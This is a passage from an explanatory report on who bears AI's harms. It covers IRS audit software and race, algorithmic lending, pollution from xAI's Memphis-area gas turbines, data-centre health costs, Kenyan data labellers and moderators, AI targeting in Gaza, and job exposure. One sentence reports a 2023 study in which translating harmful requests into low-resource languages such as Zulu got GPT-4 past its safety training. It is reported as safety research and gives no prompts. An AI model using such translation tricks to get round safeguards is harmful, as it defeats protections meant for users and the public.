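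Much of the gap arose because the IRS's software looked for overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. Such software would pick a claimant who wrongly receives $3,000 in credits because her child lived mostly with a grandparent over one who hides business income and so underpays by $10,000, of which $1,500 is wrongly claimed credit. Software that looked for all unpaid tax would pick the second. Black claimants were more often in the first claimant's position, and the largest underpayers were disproportionately not Black. When Elzayn and colleagues simulated a program that looked for all unpaid tax, it audited Black claimants at a lower rate than others and found more money, though each audit cost more.

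In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might be audited more than their share of the population would suggest. The IRS later promised substantially fewer mail audits of credits such as the Earned Income Tax Credit and adopted a new scoring system. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) traced part of the problem to birth and family records, which were more often missing for Black claimants, but could not establish whether the changes would work. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), from the Treasury's tax inspectorate, TIGTA, reported that these audits had fallen but that the IRS still had to define its process for reducing the racial gap.

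The IRS audits the very rich more than anyone else. Sahadi's *What are your chances of being audited* (2026) cites the IRS's *Compliance presence* for an audit rate of 6.6% among people who reported incomes of $10 million or more in 2021, compared with 0.3% for all filers. In fiscal 2025, after heavy staff cuts, the agency opened 26% fewer audits of people with incomes above $400,000, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Rich people are still less vulnerable to audits, because a millionaire can hand the letter to an accountant, whereas a low-income claimant often has her refund frozen until the audit is over and usually loses the credit she claimed if she doesn't reply.

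### Where automation has helped poorer people

Automation can also spare people a wrongful refusal. In 2023, after a pause during the pandemic, US states began rechecking everyone on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. KFF, a health policy research group, found that about 69% of those who lost coverage lost it over paperwork, without being found ineligible. States that could confirm a person's income from existing records renewed their coverage automatically, with no form to fill in. But in about 30 states the software checked the household instead of each member, and so dropped children who still qualified. The federal government made the states correct the error, and nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, got their coverage back. Like Robodebt, these systems followed fixed rules.

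The best evidence that machine learning itself has helped comes from lending. In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a comparison that the lender Upstart had run between a traditional model and its own, which also considers education and employment. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants at interest rates that were 16% lower on average, and applicants with incomes under $50,000 were 13% more likely to be approved. Robert Bartlett and colleagues found in a 2019 working paper on US mortgages that online lenders using algorithms still charged Black and Latino borrowers more than similar White borrowers, but the gap was 40% smaller than at face-to-face lenders.

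Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022) simulated replacing a traditional mortgage model with machine learning and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the change than White and Asian borrowers. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores predict default less accurately for low-income and minority borrowers, mainly because their credit files contain less information. A better model can do little about that without new data, such as records of rent paid on time.

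## Who lives with the pollution from AI data centres?

The best-measured case is a site that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the Tennessee-Mississippi border, where the people who live with the pollution are mostly Black and poorer than others in their counties. That isn't the national pattern. Many data centres are in well-off suburbs, and most of the harm to health comes from power stations that may be far away.

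### From the power supply to the lungs

A data centre can pollute the air in three ways. It uses grid electricity, some of which comes from power stations that burn coal or gas. It keeps diesel generators for power cuts, though in Virginia these often run for only 10 to 20 hours a year, mostly for maintenance. Some new AI data centres also have their own gas turbines, because a grid connection can take years. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI) notes that these turbines, unlike the generators, run around the clock.

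Burning fuel releases nitrogen oxides. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, inflames the airways of people close to the source, and researchers link it to childhood asthma. Over several hours in the air, nitrogen oxides form ozone and nitrate particles, and sulphur dioxide from coal also forms particles. Particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres cause asthma, heart disease and early death, even where the air meets legal standards, and the wind can carry them hundreds of miles. People near a turbine therefore breathe the most nitrogen dioxide, but many of the people who breathe the particles live elsewhere.

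### Southaven and south Memphis

xAI, which now belongs to Musk's SpaceX, built its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in south Memphis in 2024. One nearby neighbourhood is Boxtown, which had already had decades of industrial pollution, according to Fortune (2025). The company ran as many as 35 gas turbines there, then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* recounts. An investigation for TIME by Chow (2025), in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, tied the site to surges of pollution in a historically Black area.

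The turbines for the second data centre, Colossus 2, stand about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. There were at least 27 in April 2026, and Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) put the number at 69 in October.

xAI does not publish the turbines' hourly emissions, and the nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor to have worked recently is 25 km away. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, a preprint, used satellites instead. They took hourly readings of all the nitrogen dioxide in the column of air above each place, and subtracted the level 10 to 20 km away from the level within 5 km of the turbines. Then they compared the result with the same hours and dates in 2024 and 2025, which removes the effect of the seasons. From April to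 July 2026 the difference grew by an amount equal to about 49% of the earlier average over the site. Residents did not necessarily breathe 49% more nitrogen dioxide, because a column includes air far above their heads.

Readings from a second satellite showed that this was the most unusual increase at any of 656 US urban locations in any year since 2020. The increase grew as xAI added turbines, and it stretched downwind. Two nearby gas power stations could have caused it only if they had emitted about 75 times as much as they did. This is strong evidence that the turbines are responsible.

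Qiang and colleagues drew a boundary around the area where the increase was largest and counted about 116,100 people inside it. About 76% of them are Black and 27% live below the poverty line. The figures are 52% and 18% in Shelby County, which contains Memphis, and 33% and 10% in DeSoto County, which contains Southaven. Two-thirds of the people in the hotspot live in Tennessee and have no say over what Mississippi permits.

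The result does not depend on which boundary is used. In July 2026, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* used a simple five-mile circle and compared residents on each side of the state line with their own county. On the Mississippi side 46% of residents were Black, against 33% across the county, and on the Tennessee side 94% were, against 52%. Reuters also found that estimated asthma rates were higher than in the surrounding county in 27 of the 28 census tracts (small areas of a few thousand people) inside the circle. This shows that the neighbours were already more vulnerable, not that the turbines made them ill.

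Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year through nitrate particles, or about 8.5 if they use a more recent study of how particles affect death rates. Only half of those deaths occur within about 150 km, an area far larger than the hotspot, and 82% occur outside Mississippi. So the neighbours breathe the worst air, but most of the deaths would be among people who live farther away. The estimate leaves out asthma from nitrogen dioxide, deaths from ozone and the particles emitted directly in the exhaust, so it probably understates the neighbours' share of the harm.

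Some of the turbines have a catalyst that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Those without it generated about 78% of the electricity and about 98% of the nitrogen oxides, and fitting it to all of them would prevent about 88% of the deaths. Over 30 years, the benefits of the catalyst on a new turbine are about one and a half times its cost. The benefits are less than the cost over a stay of one or two years, or even over 30 years if Mississippi counts only those to its own residents. But the turbines will last much longer than their stay in Southaven, and the firm that leases them to xAI writes them off over 25 years.

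Connecting the site to the grid would have moved much of the damage away from south Memphis, but would not have eliminated it. Once Qiang and colleagues counted sulphur dioxide and direct particles as well, their main model showed the turbines doing about as much damage per unit of electricity as the regional grid, which still uses some coal.

### The permits and the lawsuit

Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no air permit because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that even temporary turbines need permits if their emissions are high enough. Nearly two weeks later, more than a dozen of the turbines were still running without permits, according to thermal drone images in Floodlight's *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk’s AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air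 Regulations*.

The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, sued in April. Federal law requires a permit for a plant that could emit more than 100 US tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. Reuters calculated that 30 of the turbines could emit nearly 2,500 tons if they ran constantly at 80% of capacity, and the NAACP says the whole site could emit more than 5,000. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines actually emitted at a rate of about 2,100 US tons a year between April and July. The higher figures matter in court because the law concerns what a plant could emit, but the estimate of actual emissions is a better guide to what people breathed.

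xAI argued that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that the law allowing citizens to bring such cases was unconstitutional. Judge Debra Brown rejected all three arguments on 30 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She had not yet decided whether to stop the turbines while the case continues. Eleven days earlier she had refused the Justice Department's request to end the suit. The department had argued that restricting the turbines would threaten national security, since the Pentagon uses a version of xAI's Grok chatbot for targeting and intelligence, but Brown called that concern irrelevant to the case, Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports.

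xAI did not answer Reuters' questions, so its case has to come from its court filings and a few announcements. In August it said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). Mississippi approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines in March, and all of them must have the catalyst. The state maintains that the temporary turbines comply with its rules and has let some stay five months longer.

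There is also an economic case for xAI's Memphis site. Mayor Paul Young told residents in 2025 that a quarter of the company's city property tax must go to neighbourhoods within five miles of the site, and that the project had received no tax incentives. This could be worth a good deal to communities that have waited a long time for investment, but it does not help families across the state line in Mississippi, because they live outside the city.

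### The national cost

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, estimated the health cost of pollution from all US data centres, not only those that run AI. They estimated the pollution from the centres' electricity use and backup generators, then used an EPA model to predict how it would spread and how much illness and death it would cause. They put the 2023 cost at $6.7 billion, including about 430 deaths. That is about 1.3% of the health cost of burning fuel in US power stations, factories and buildings. For 2028 they project a cost of between $11.7 billion and $20.9 billion, depending on how fast the industry grows.

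About 92% of that cost comes from the grid and 8% from backup generators. The generator estimate assumes that they emit 10% of what their permits allow. Virginia's generators emitted about 7% in 2023, which would cut their estimated damage from $220–300 million a year to about $150–210 million. Masley, a blogger, finds even this sort of figure implausible compared with the roughly $1.2 billion that the two biggest data-centre counties in Northern Virginia collect in tax, but tax revenue is not evidence of how much the generators emit.

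*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, estimates that pollution from about 2,800 data centres caused $24.6 billion of damage in 2025, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. The estimate uses each centre's location and power capacity, and assumes that each runs at 55% of capacity and draws the average mix of power in its region. Of the total, $20 billion is climate damage, which falls on the whole world and largely on people in the future. The other $4.6 billion is damage from local air pollution. Muller provisionally guesses that AI uses 15% of data-centre electricity, which would make its share of the local damage about $0.7 billion. The 15% figure comes from a 2025 publication, and AI's share has probably risen since.

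Han and colleagues' estimate of the health cost per unit of grid electricity is nearly twice Muller's. Han and colleagues used a different model, and their forecasts of power-station emissions include regulations only up to May 2018, which may explain part of the gap. Both estimates assume average grid power. If the extra demand is keeping old coal plants open, as Han and colleagues report from some regions, the true damage is higher. All these deaths are model estimates, and nobody has yet checked them by following the health of people who live near data centres. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* that the effects "remain poorly quantified".

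### Do data centres go to poor and minority areas?

Loudoun County, Virginia, has the largest concentration of data centres in the United States, but it does not fit easily with the common claim, found in the Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide*, that marginalised communities host a disproportionate share of them. The county's median household income is more than twice the national figure. It is also slightly less White than the country as a whole, with a large Asian population. A new data centre there could count as a burden on a community of colour if judged by race, or on a very wealthy community if judged by income.

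National findings also depend on the comparison group. EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* examined the roughly 4 million people who live within a mile of 550 data centres. The share who were people of colour was above the national median, and their air was dirtier, though they were not usually poorer. But many data centres are on the edges of big cities, which are less White and more polluted than the country as a whole. A fairer comparison is with other places where the data centres might have been built. Census tracts with data centres tend to be thinly populated, and they are not systematically poorer or less White than tracts without them.

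Some alarming statistics about where data centres are located are close to what chance would produce. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a national study in which nearly half of data centres were in tracts with above-average social vulnerability, a measure that includes poverty and education, but roughly half of all tracts would fit that description. Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers* reports that nearly half of 81 data centres were in tracts scoring 7 or more on the state's ten-point map of health burdens. The map sorts tracts into ten equal groups, so we would expect about 40% by chance, only modestly less than the reported share.

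Averages can hide cases where race or money decided the site. Mahoney (2026) reports that developers proposed one of the South's largest data-centre complexes for a rural Black community in Colleton County, South Carolina, after failing to build a similar one in a mostly White county in Georgia. When one community can refuse a project, developers may move it to one that can't, though we can't tell from a single example how often this happens.

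The people who breathe a data centre's pollution also don't necessarily live near it. In Han and colleagues' model, the damage from generators at Virginia's data centres is highest per household in Fairfax City, at about $100 a year, and Loudoun is in the top ten. Both places are rich. When the model includes pollution from grid electricity, several counties in West Virginia are among the worst affected, because coal plants there supply Virginia's data centres. West Virginia is one of the poorest and Whitest states in the country.

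### Noise, water and electricity bills

People in Southaven say the turbines sound like jet engines. Ervin Laws, who is in his twenties, told Reuters that the noise wakes him at night and that he can't do anything about it because Musk has more money. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026) found reported levels from 39 to over 70 decibels at various sites, many of them from residents' own meters. It found no peer-reviewed measurements of any named large US data centre and no epidemiological study of people living near data centres. The standard decibel scale also gives little weight to low-pitched hum, which is what most people complain about, so a data centre can meet the legal limit and still keep the neighbours awake.

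Residents of well-off areas also complain about noise from data centres. In Loudoun County, a county supervisor measured 51 to 53 decibels at the boundary of a home near a data centre with gas turbines, just under the 55-decibel limit. At Great Oak, a subdivision in neighbouring Prince William County, new fans at Amazon's data centres cut the noise by about 10 decibels. Residents put the cost at around $30 million.

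Less is known about data centres' water use. They can use a lot of water for cooling, but companies often do not disclose how much a particular site uses (Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026, *EJAI*). Without that figure, residents can't tell whether a data centre is straining their supply.

Data centres could also raise electricity bills for households that live far from them. Utilities build power plants and lines to serve data centres, often offer them a discounted rate, and may recover part of the cost from households, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*. Earthjustice represents the NAACP against xAI, so it is not a neutral source. *The Health Risks of Data Centers* (2026), an advocacy fact sheet from the Environmental Health Project, warns that some household rates could rise by up to 25% without strong regulation, but this is not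 a measured increase. Any rise would take a larger share of income from poorer households. An extra $20 a month is 1.2% of a $20,000 annual income and 0.12% of a $200,000 one.

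## Which costs of AI fall on the Global South?

Poorer countries do much of the low-paid and sometimes traumatic work behind AI, and their people use AI the least. Few people have measured whether AI systems themselves do more damage there than in rich countries, so that is less clear.

Writers often conflate the harm AI systems do with the costs of producing them and exclusion from their benefits. A better model might correct a mistranslation, but it would not raise the wages of the people who labelled its data, and someone without an internet connection is excluded from AI's benefits rather than harmed by it. Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, combine drone strikes, lost call-centre jobs and electronic waste in a single argument that people in the South already face dangers as grave as superintelligence. Their examples are worth checking separately.

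### Errors in languages with little data

Language models learn from text, and the web has far more of it in English than in Yoruba or Amharic. OpenAI had professional translators put a large set of exam questions into 14 languages and published its models' scores. Its o1 model, from December 2024, answered about 92% correctly in English and 75% in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. Eight months later, GPT-5 scored about 81% in Yoruba, roughly ten points below its scores in Spanish and Hindi. The gap depends on how much text exists in a language rather than how rich its speakers are, since most Hindi speakers live in a lower-middle-income country.

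Safety training is also weaker in some languages. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into several languages, such as Zulu. GPT-4 gave a usable answer to 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with less than 1% in English. That was an early model. There is still no good count of people harmed by either kind of error.

Social media companies also use machine-learned filters to remove posts. Meta staff estimated in 2020 that its terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, according to internal documents reported by Politico and other outlets. Filters can also miss dangerous posts, which a separate ranking algorithm can spread.

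Plaintiffs in a case before Kenya's High Court allege that Meta's ranking algorithms amplified hateful content during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, recounts how Facebook posts in 2021 identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the region's main political party. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. His son, another Ethiopian and a Kenyan legal institute sued Meta in December 2022. Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya, but the court disagreed because Facebook was running a content review centre in Nairobi when the plaintiffs sued.

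The posts and the murder are well documented. No court has yet ruled on whether the algorithm increased the posts' audience, or whether the killers acted because of the posts. The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026 for an argument about new evidence.

### Weapons in Libya and Gaza

The usual example of a weapon that may have attacked people on its own comes from Libya. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's government had used drones in 2020 to pursue the retreating fighters of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. The drones included the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which the panel said could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had picked and struck a target by itself, or that one had killed anybody. The manufacturer says a human operator has to order the strike.

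Singh and Vale write that countries of the North mostly operate AI weapons against people in the South, and they cite the Libyan case. There, however, one Libyan side used a Turkish weapon on another. Singh and Vale's evidence of civilian deaths since 2012 starts with a report on people killed by remotely piloted drones, and AI did not choose those targets.

The evidence of AI's role in Gaza is much better, though Israel disputes some of it. The Israeli military has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel, which recommends targets for officers to review. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine on a second system, Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, knowing that about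 one in ten was wrong. The military replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

The officers also said that commanders allowed strikes to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, a rule that would have killed many civilians even if the target list had contained no errors. By the end of 2025 Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead, but nobody has established how many died in strikes that software recommended. An Israeli officer told the Associated Press in 2025 that he had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic.

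### The people who label the data

AI systems depend on data workers, who prepare training data and check output. They draw boxes around objects in images, transcribe speech, rate answers, or mark violent and sexual text so that a filter can learn to recognise it. Content moderators, who decide which posts to remove, can also act as data workers, because companies can train filters on their decisions.

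The best-documented employer of data labellers is Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, Kenya. One of its labellers, who goes by Kamau, described his job in Diario de León's *La cara oculta de la IA de Meta*. He tagged images, reviewed videos and annotated text and audio for Meta. He earned 32,154 Kenyan shillings a month plus a bonus of 2,173, a little under €250 in total. Some of the footage came from Meta's camera glasses and showed people in private moments, though Kamau thought the press had exaggerated this. He said that after taxes he had almost nothing to cover his needs. But he had earned about 7,000 shillings a month as a security guard, and the new job let him move into a home of his own.

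A randomised trial supports his account. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, randomly assigned applicants to training, training plus a referral for a job at Sama, or a control group. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, summarises the results for the 1,115 young people who took part. Those with the referral earned 37% more a month than the control group, and women earned 60% more. Training alone made no difference to earnings or employment after two and a half years, so the job produced the gains. Pay at Sama's Nairobi office was about $301 a month with benefits, roughly two and a half times the formal minimum wage.

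In 2023 TIME reported that Sama's workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, which had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Even if the job was better than anything else on offer, the pay may not have been fair, because the workers received only a small part of what OpenAI had agreed to pay.

Freelancers have less protection. In 2023 the Washington Post interviewed 36 people in the Philippines who labelled data through Remotasks, a platform owned by the US company Scale AI, and 34 said the platform had delayed, cut or cancelled payments they had earned. In 2025 the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that moderators in Ghana who worked on Meta's platforms through a contractor earned about 1,300 cedis (£64) a month before bonuses.

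These jobs can also disappear quickly. On 16 April 2026 Sama gave notice to 1,108 workers in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that campaigns for tech workers, said the workers had six days' warning, according to LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*. The trial took place while Sama was hiring, and Vota points out that nobody has measured what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills look for work in one city at once.

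### Trauma, and the court cases in Kenya

In 2024 Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 former Facebook moderators and judged that 81% had severe post-traumatic stress disorder. They had volunteered for assessment as part of a lawsuit seeking compensation, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the disorder is among moderators generally. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 moderators who were not picked for a lawsuit, and more than a quarter showed moderate to severe psychological distress. Distress was worse among those who saw disturbing material more often, as we would expect if the work caused it.

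Moderators in rich countries suffer from this too. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by more than 11,000 American moderators. No court had awarded the Kenyan moderators anything by November 2026.

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over working conditions. A group of more than 180 former moderators accuses the companies of human trafficking, forced labour, unfair dismissal and psychological harm. Their case was before the labour court in Nairobi on 19 October 2026, and the court has yet to establish any of the claims, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). Another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation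 claims*.

In the main ruling so far, in September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company. Less than two months later, the government published a bill with new rules on responsibility for outsourced workers, and in December President William Ruto said of Sama's legal troubles that "we have changed the law". But Business Day's *Inside Kenya’s hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) reports that the National Assembly passed the amendments only in August 2026, and that they were still awaiting his assent in late September.

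The amendments make the contractor liable for workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work, which in practice would free clients such as Meta from liability, according to Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026). Perrigo reported on 9 November that one such contractor, Sama, was winding down and selling its assets (*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Under the new rules, a worker whose employer closed this way might have nobody to collect from. The existing suits also name Meta, and it is not clear that the new rules would apply to them.

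### Minerals, e-waste and water

AI hardware contains metals from poorer countries, but it uses only a small part of what they produce. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines around three-quarters of the world's cobalt, some of it by hand and with child labour, but most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that by 2030 data centres would need about 2% as much copper and silicon as the world used at the time of the estimate. For gallium, almost all of which comes from China, the figure was about 11%.

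Tantalum, a metal used in the capacitors of most electronics, has a closer link to violence. The M23 rebel group took the Rubaya mines in eastern Congo in 2024. The mines supply roughly 15% of the world's tantalum, and UN experts estimated that M23 was collecting about $800,000 a month by taxing the trade. Phone and car makers also use tantalum, and nobody has traced how much of Rubaya's output ends up in AI servers.

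Poorer countries also bear some of the harm from electronic waste. The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor* estimated that the world produced 62 million tonnes in 2022, of which about 3.3 million tonnes went from high-income countries to poorer ones without proper controls. Workers there often burn cables or strip boards by hand, which exposes them and their families to lead. Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that generative AI could add a total of 1.2 million to 5 million tonnes between 2020 and 2030. Even the higher figure is only about 8% of the e-waste produced in 2022 alone. AI adds to an existing injustice but accounts for little of it so far.

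The burden of data centres' water use depends on where they are, and most are outside the Global South, unless China counts as part of it. The United States, China and Europe accounted for about 85% of the electricity that data centres used in 2024, according to the IEA. Some projects elsewhere have still caused serious disputes. In 2023, during Uruguay's worst drought in decades, residents learned that a planned Google data centre would take 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, about as much as 55,000 people use at home. In Chile, a court partly withdrew the permit for another Google project in 2024 and told the authorities to consider climate change. Google switched both designs to air cooling, which uses far less water.

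### Who has access

About 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income countries, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. World Bank researchers led by Yan Liu estimated that in mid-2025 ChatGPT reached 24% of internet users in high-income countries, 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The upper-middle-income figure understates overall AI use because it includes China, where ChatGPT is not available and people use local chatbots.

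The gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South is growing by one measure and shrinking by another. Microsoft, which estimates use of all generative AI partly from its own data, reported that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used it in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% in the Global South. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points since the first half of the year, when the figures were 22.9% and 13.1%. But OpenAI found that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Use can grow faster in poor countries while the gap in percentage points widens. For example, if use rises from 1% to 4% in a poor country and from 20% to 30% in a rich one, the gap grows from 19 to 26 points.

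Most forecasts are gloomy for poorer countries. Economists at the International Monetary Fund projected in 2025 that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Rich countries have more office work that AI can speed up, and better infrastructure and skills for using it. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) warned that AI could reverse the long catch-up by poorer countries in Asia and the Pacific. These projections rest on models and judgement and depend heavily on how cheap AI becomes.

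### Call centres and coding

The Philippine outsourcing industry grew from about 1.4 million workers in 2021 to 1.8 million in 2024, by its trade association's count, although Singh and Vale had expected chatbots to leave many people in places like the Philippines without an income. They cited a 2021 forecast that the bots would soon be used 35% of the time. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents, most in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour with it, and the newest workers gained most. That is good for the agents as long as the number of customers keeps growing; otherwise, the company needs fewer of them.

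Signs of trouble are clearer in India and its neighbours. The World Bank reported in October 2025 that South Asian job listings for the occupations AI can most easily replace had fallen by about 20%, relative to other jobs, since ChatGPT appeared. Young office workers with middling qualifications were the most exposed. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, though its chief executive blamed mismatched skills rather than AI. Total employment in India's IT industry was still rising slowly that year.

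The measured effect by 2025 was a drop in hiring for some jobs, but no collapse in the total. AI has since improved a great deal, particularly at programming, and these figures are too old to show the effect of those improvements.

### Gains, and governments that want more AI

Trials have found benefits from AI tutoring in poorer countries. In Ghana, Owen Henkel and colleagues gave about 1,000 pupils two half-hour sessions a week with Rori, a maths tutor that runs on WhatsApp. After eight months, their scores had risen by about 0.37 standard deviations more than those of other pupils, a large effect for an education programme. Rori cost roughly $5 per pupil. A World Bank trial in Nigeria found a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations from six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of that gain may have come from the additional teaching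 rather than the chatbot.

Penda Health and OpenAI compared 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi where some clinicians had an AI tool that warned of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, though their patients did not report feeling significantly better afterwards. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave an AI business adviser to Kenyan entrepreneurs and found no effect on average, because those who had been doing well improved and those who had been struggling did worse.

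Many governments in the Global South think too little AI is a bigger danger than too much. The African Union adopted a continental strategy in 2024 that treats AI mainly as a means of development, and India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" among their principles. Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs, which helps explain why it took Sama's side. Citizens do not always share their government's preferences. James Oyange, a former moderator, told Business Day that the Kenyan government was "taking Big Tech's side".

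A taxonomy of AI risks from researchers at Ashoka University and the EkStep Foundation, an Indian non-profit, shows what priorities a developing country might set, though it is not government policy. In *ASTRA*, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) count a missed benefit as a risk. They regard an AI tool for farmers as a failure if it helps large landowners but not smallholders with poor connectivity, even if it harms nobody directly. They rank exclusion from digital services and inequality between regions above the dangers of self-driving cars, and worry about welfare systems that overlook people entitled to help. They also include caste, which Western lists leave out. For example, credit models trained on the borrowing of upper-caste city dwellers may treat everyone else as a bad risk.

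Aggarwal and colleagues count something as an AI safety risk only if a new version of the system could reduce it. This leaves out autonomous weapons that work as intended, and would also leave out a moderator's trauma or a labeller's unpaid wages, since no software update would fix either. The first version of their work covers only education and lending. Its long list of risks is mostly about bias, bad information and poor connections, but one entry covers dangerous capabilities, such as a model that explains how to make a harmful biological compound.

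## Which AI harms reach the well-off, and how complete are the records?

Several AI harms affect well-off people. AI can do more of the work in well-paid office jobs than in low-paid manual ones, investment fraudsters look for people with savings, and sexual deepfakes have targeted film stars and schoolgirls in rich suburbs. Money helps most after the harm, when it pays for lawyers, treatment or time to find another job. Public records of AI incidents leave out the victims' incomes and miss most of what happens outside a few countries, so it is hard to measure how these harms divide between rich and poor.

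### Office jobs

Economists measure a job's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. Rakesh Kochhar of the Pew Research Center estimated in 2023 that Americans in the most exposed jobs earned $33 an hour on average, while those in the least exposed jobs earned $20. About 27% of workers with a university degree were in the most exposed jobs, compared with 12% of those who had only finished high school. By race and ethnicity, the shares were 24% for Asian workers, 20% for White workers, 15% for Black workers and 13% for Hispanic workers.

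Workers exposed to AI can benefit from it, and a lawyer whose research takes half as long may earn more. The job losses measured so far are among beginners. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed US jobs was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers. A trainee programmer and her manager are about equally exposed in Kochhar's estimates, but the trainee seems to have been hurt first. AI may not be the only cause, because higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies also reduced recruitment.

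Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre (2026) estimated who could recover from losing a job exposed to AI, using workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job markets. Of about 37 million US workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, about 26 million were better placed than average to adapt. About 6 million were both highly exposed and badly placed to adapt. Most of these were clerks, secretaries and other office staff on modest pay, and 86% were women. So exposure rises with income, but the exposed workers least able to recover are mostly not well paid. The same is true of outsourced office workers in India and the Philippines.

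### Sexual deepfakes

Apps can now turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude or pornographic image. Security Hero, a company that reviews identity-protection services, surveyed deepfake pornography online in 2023 and found that 99% of the people shown were women and 94% worked in entertainment. The survey covered public videos, so it missed pictures shared in private chats. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography.

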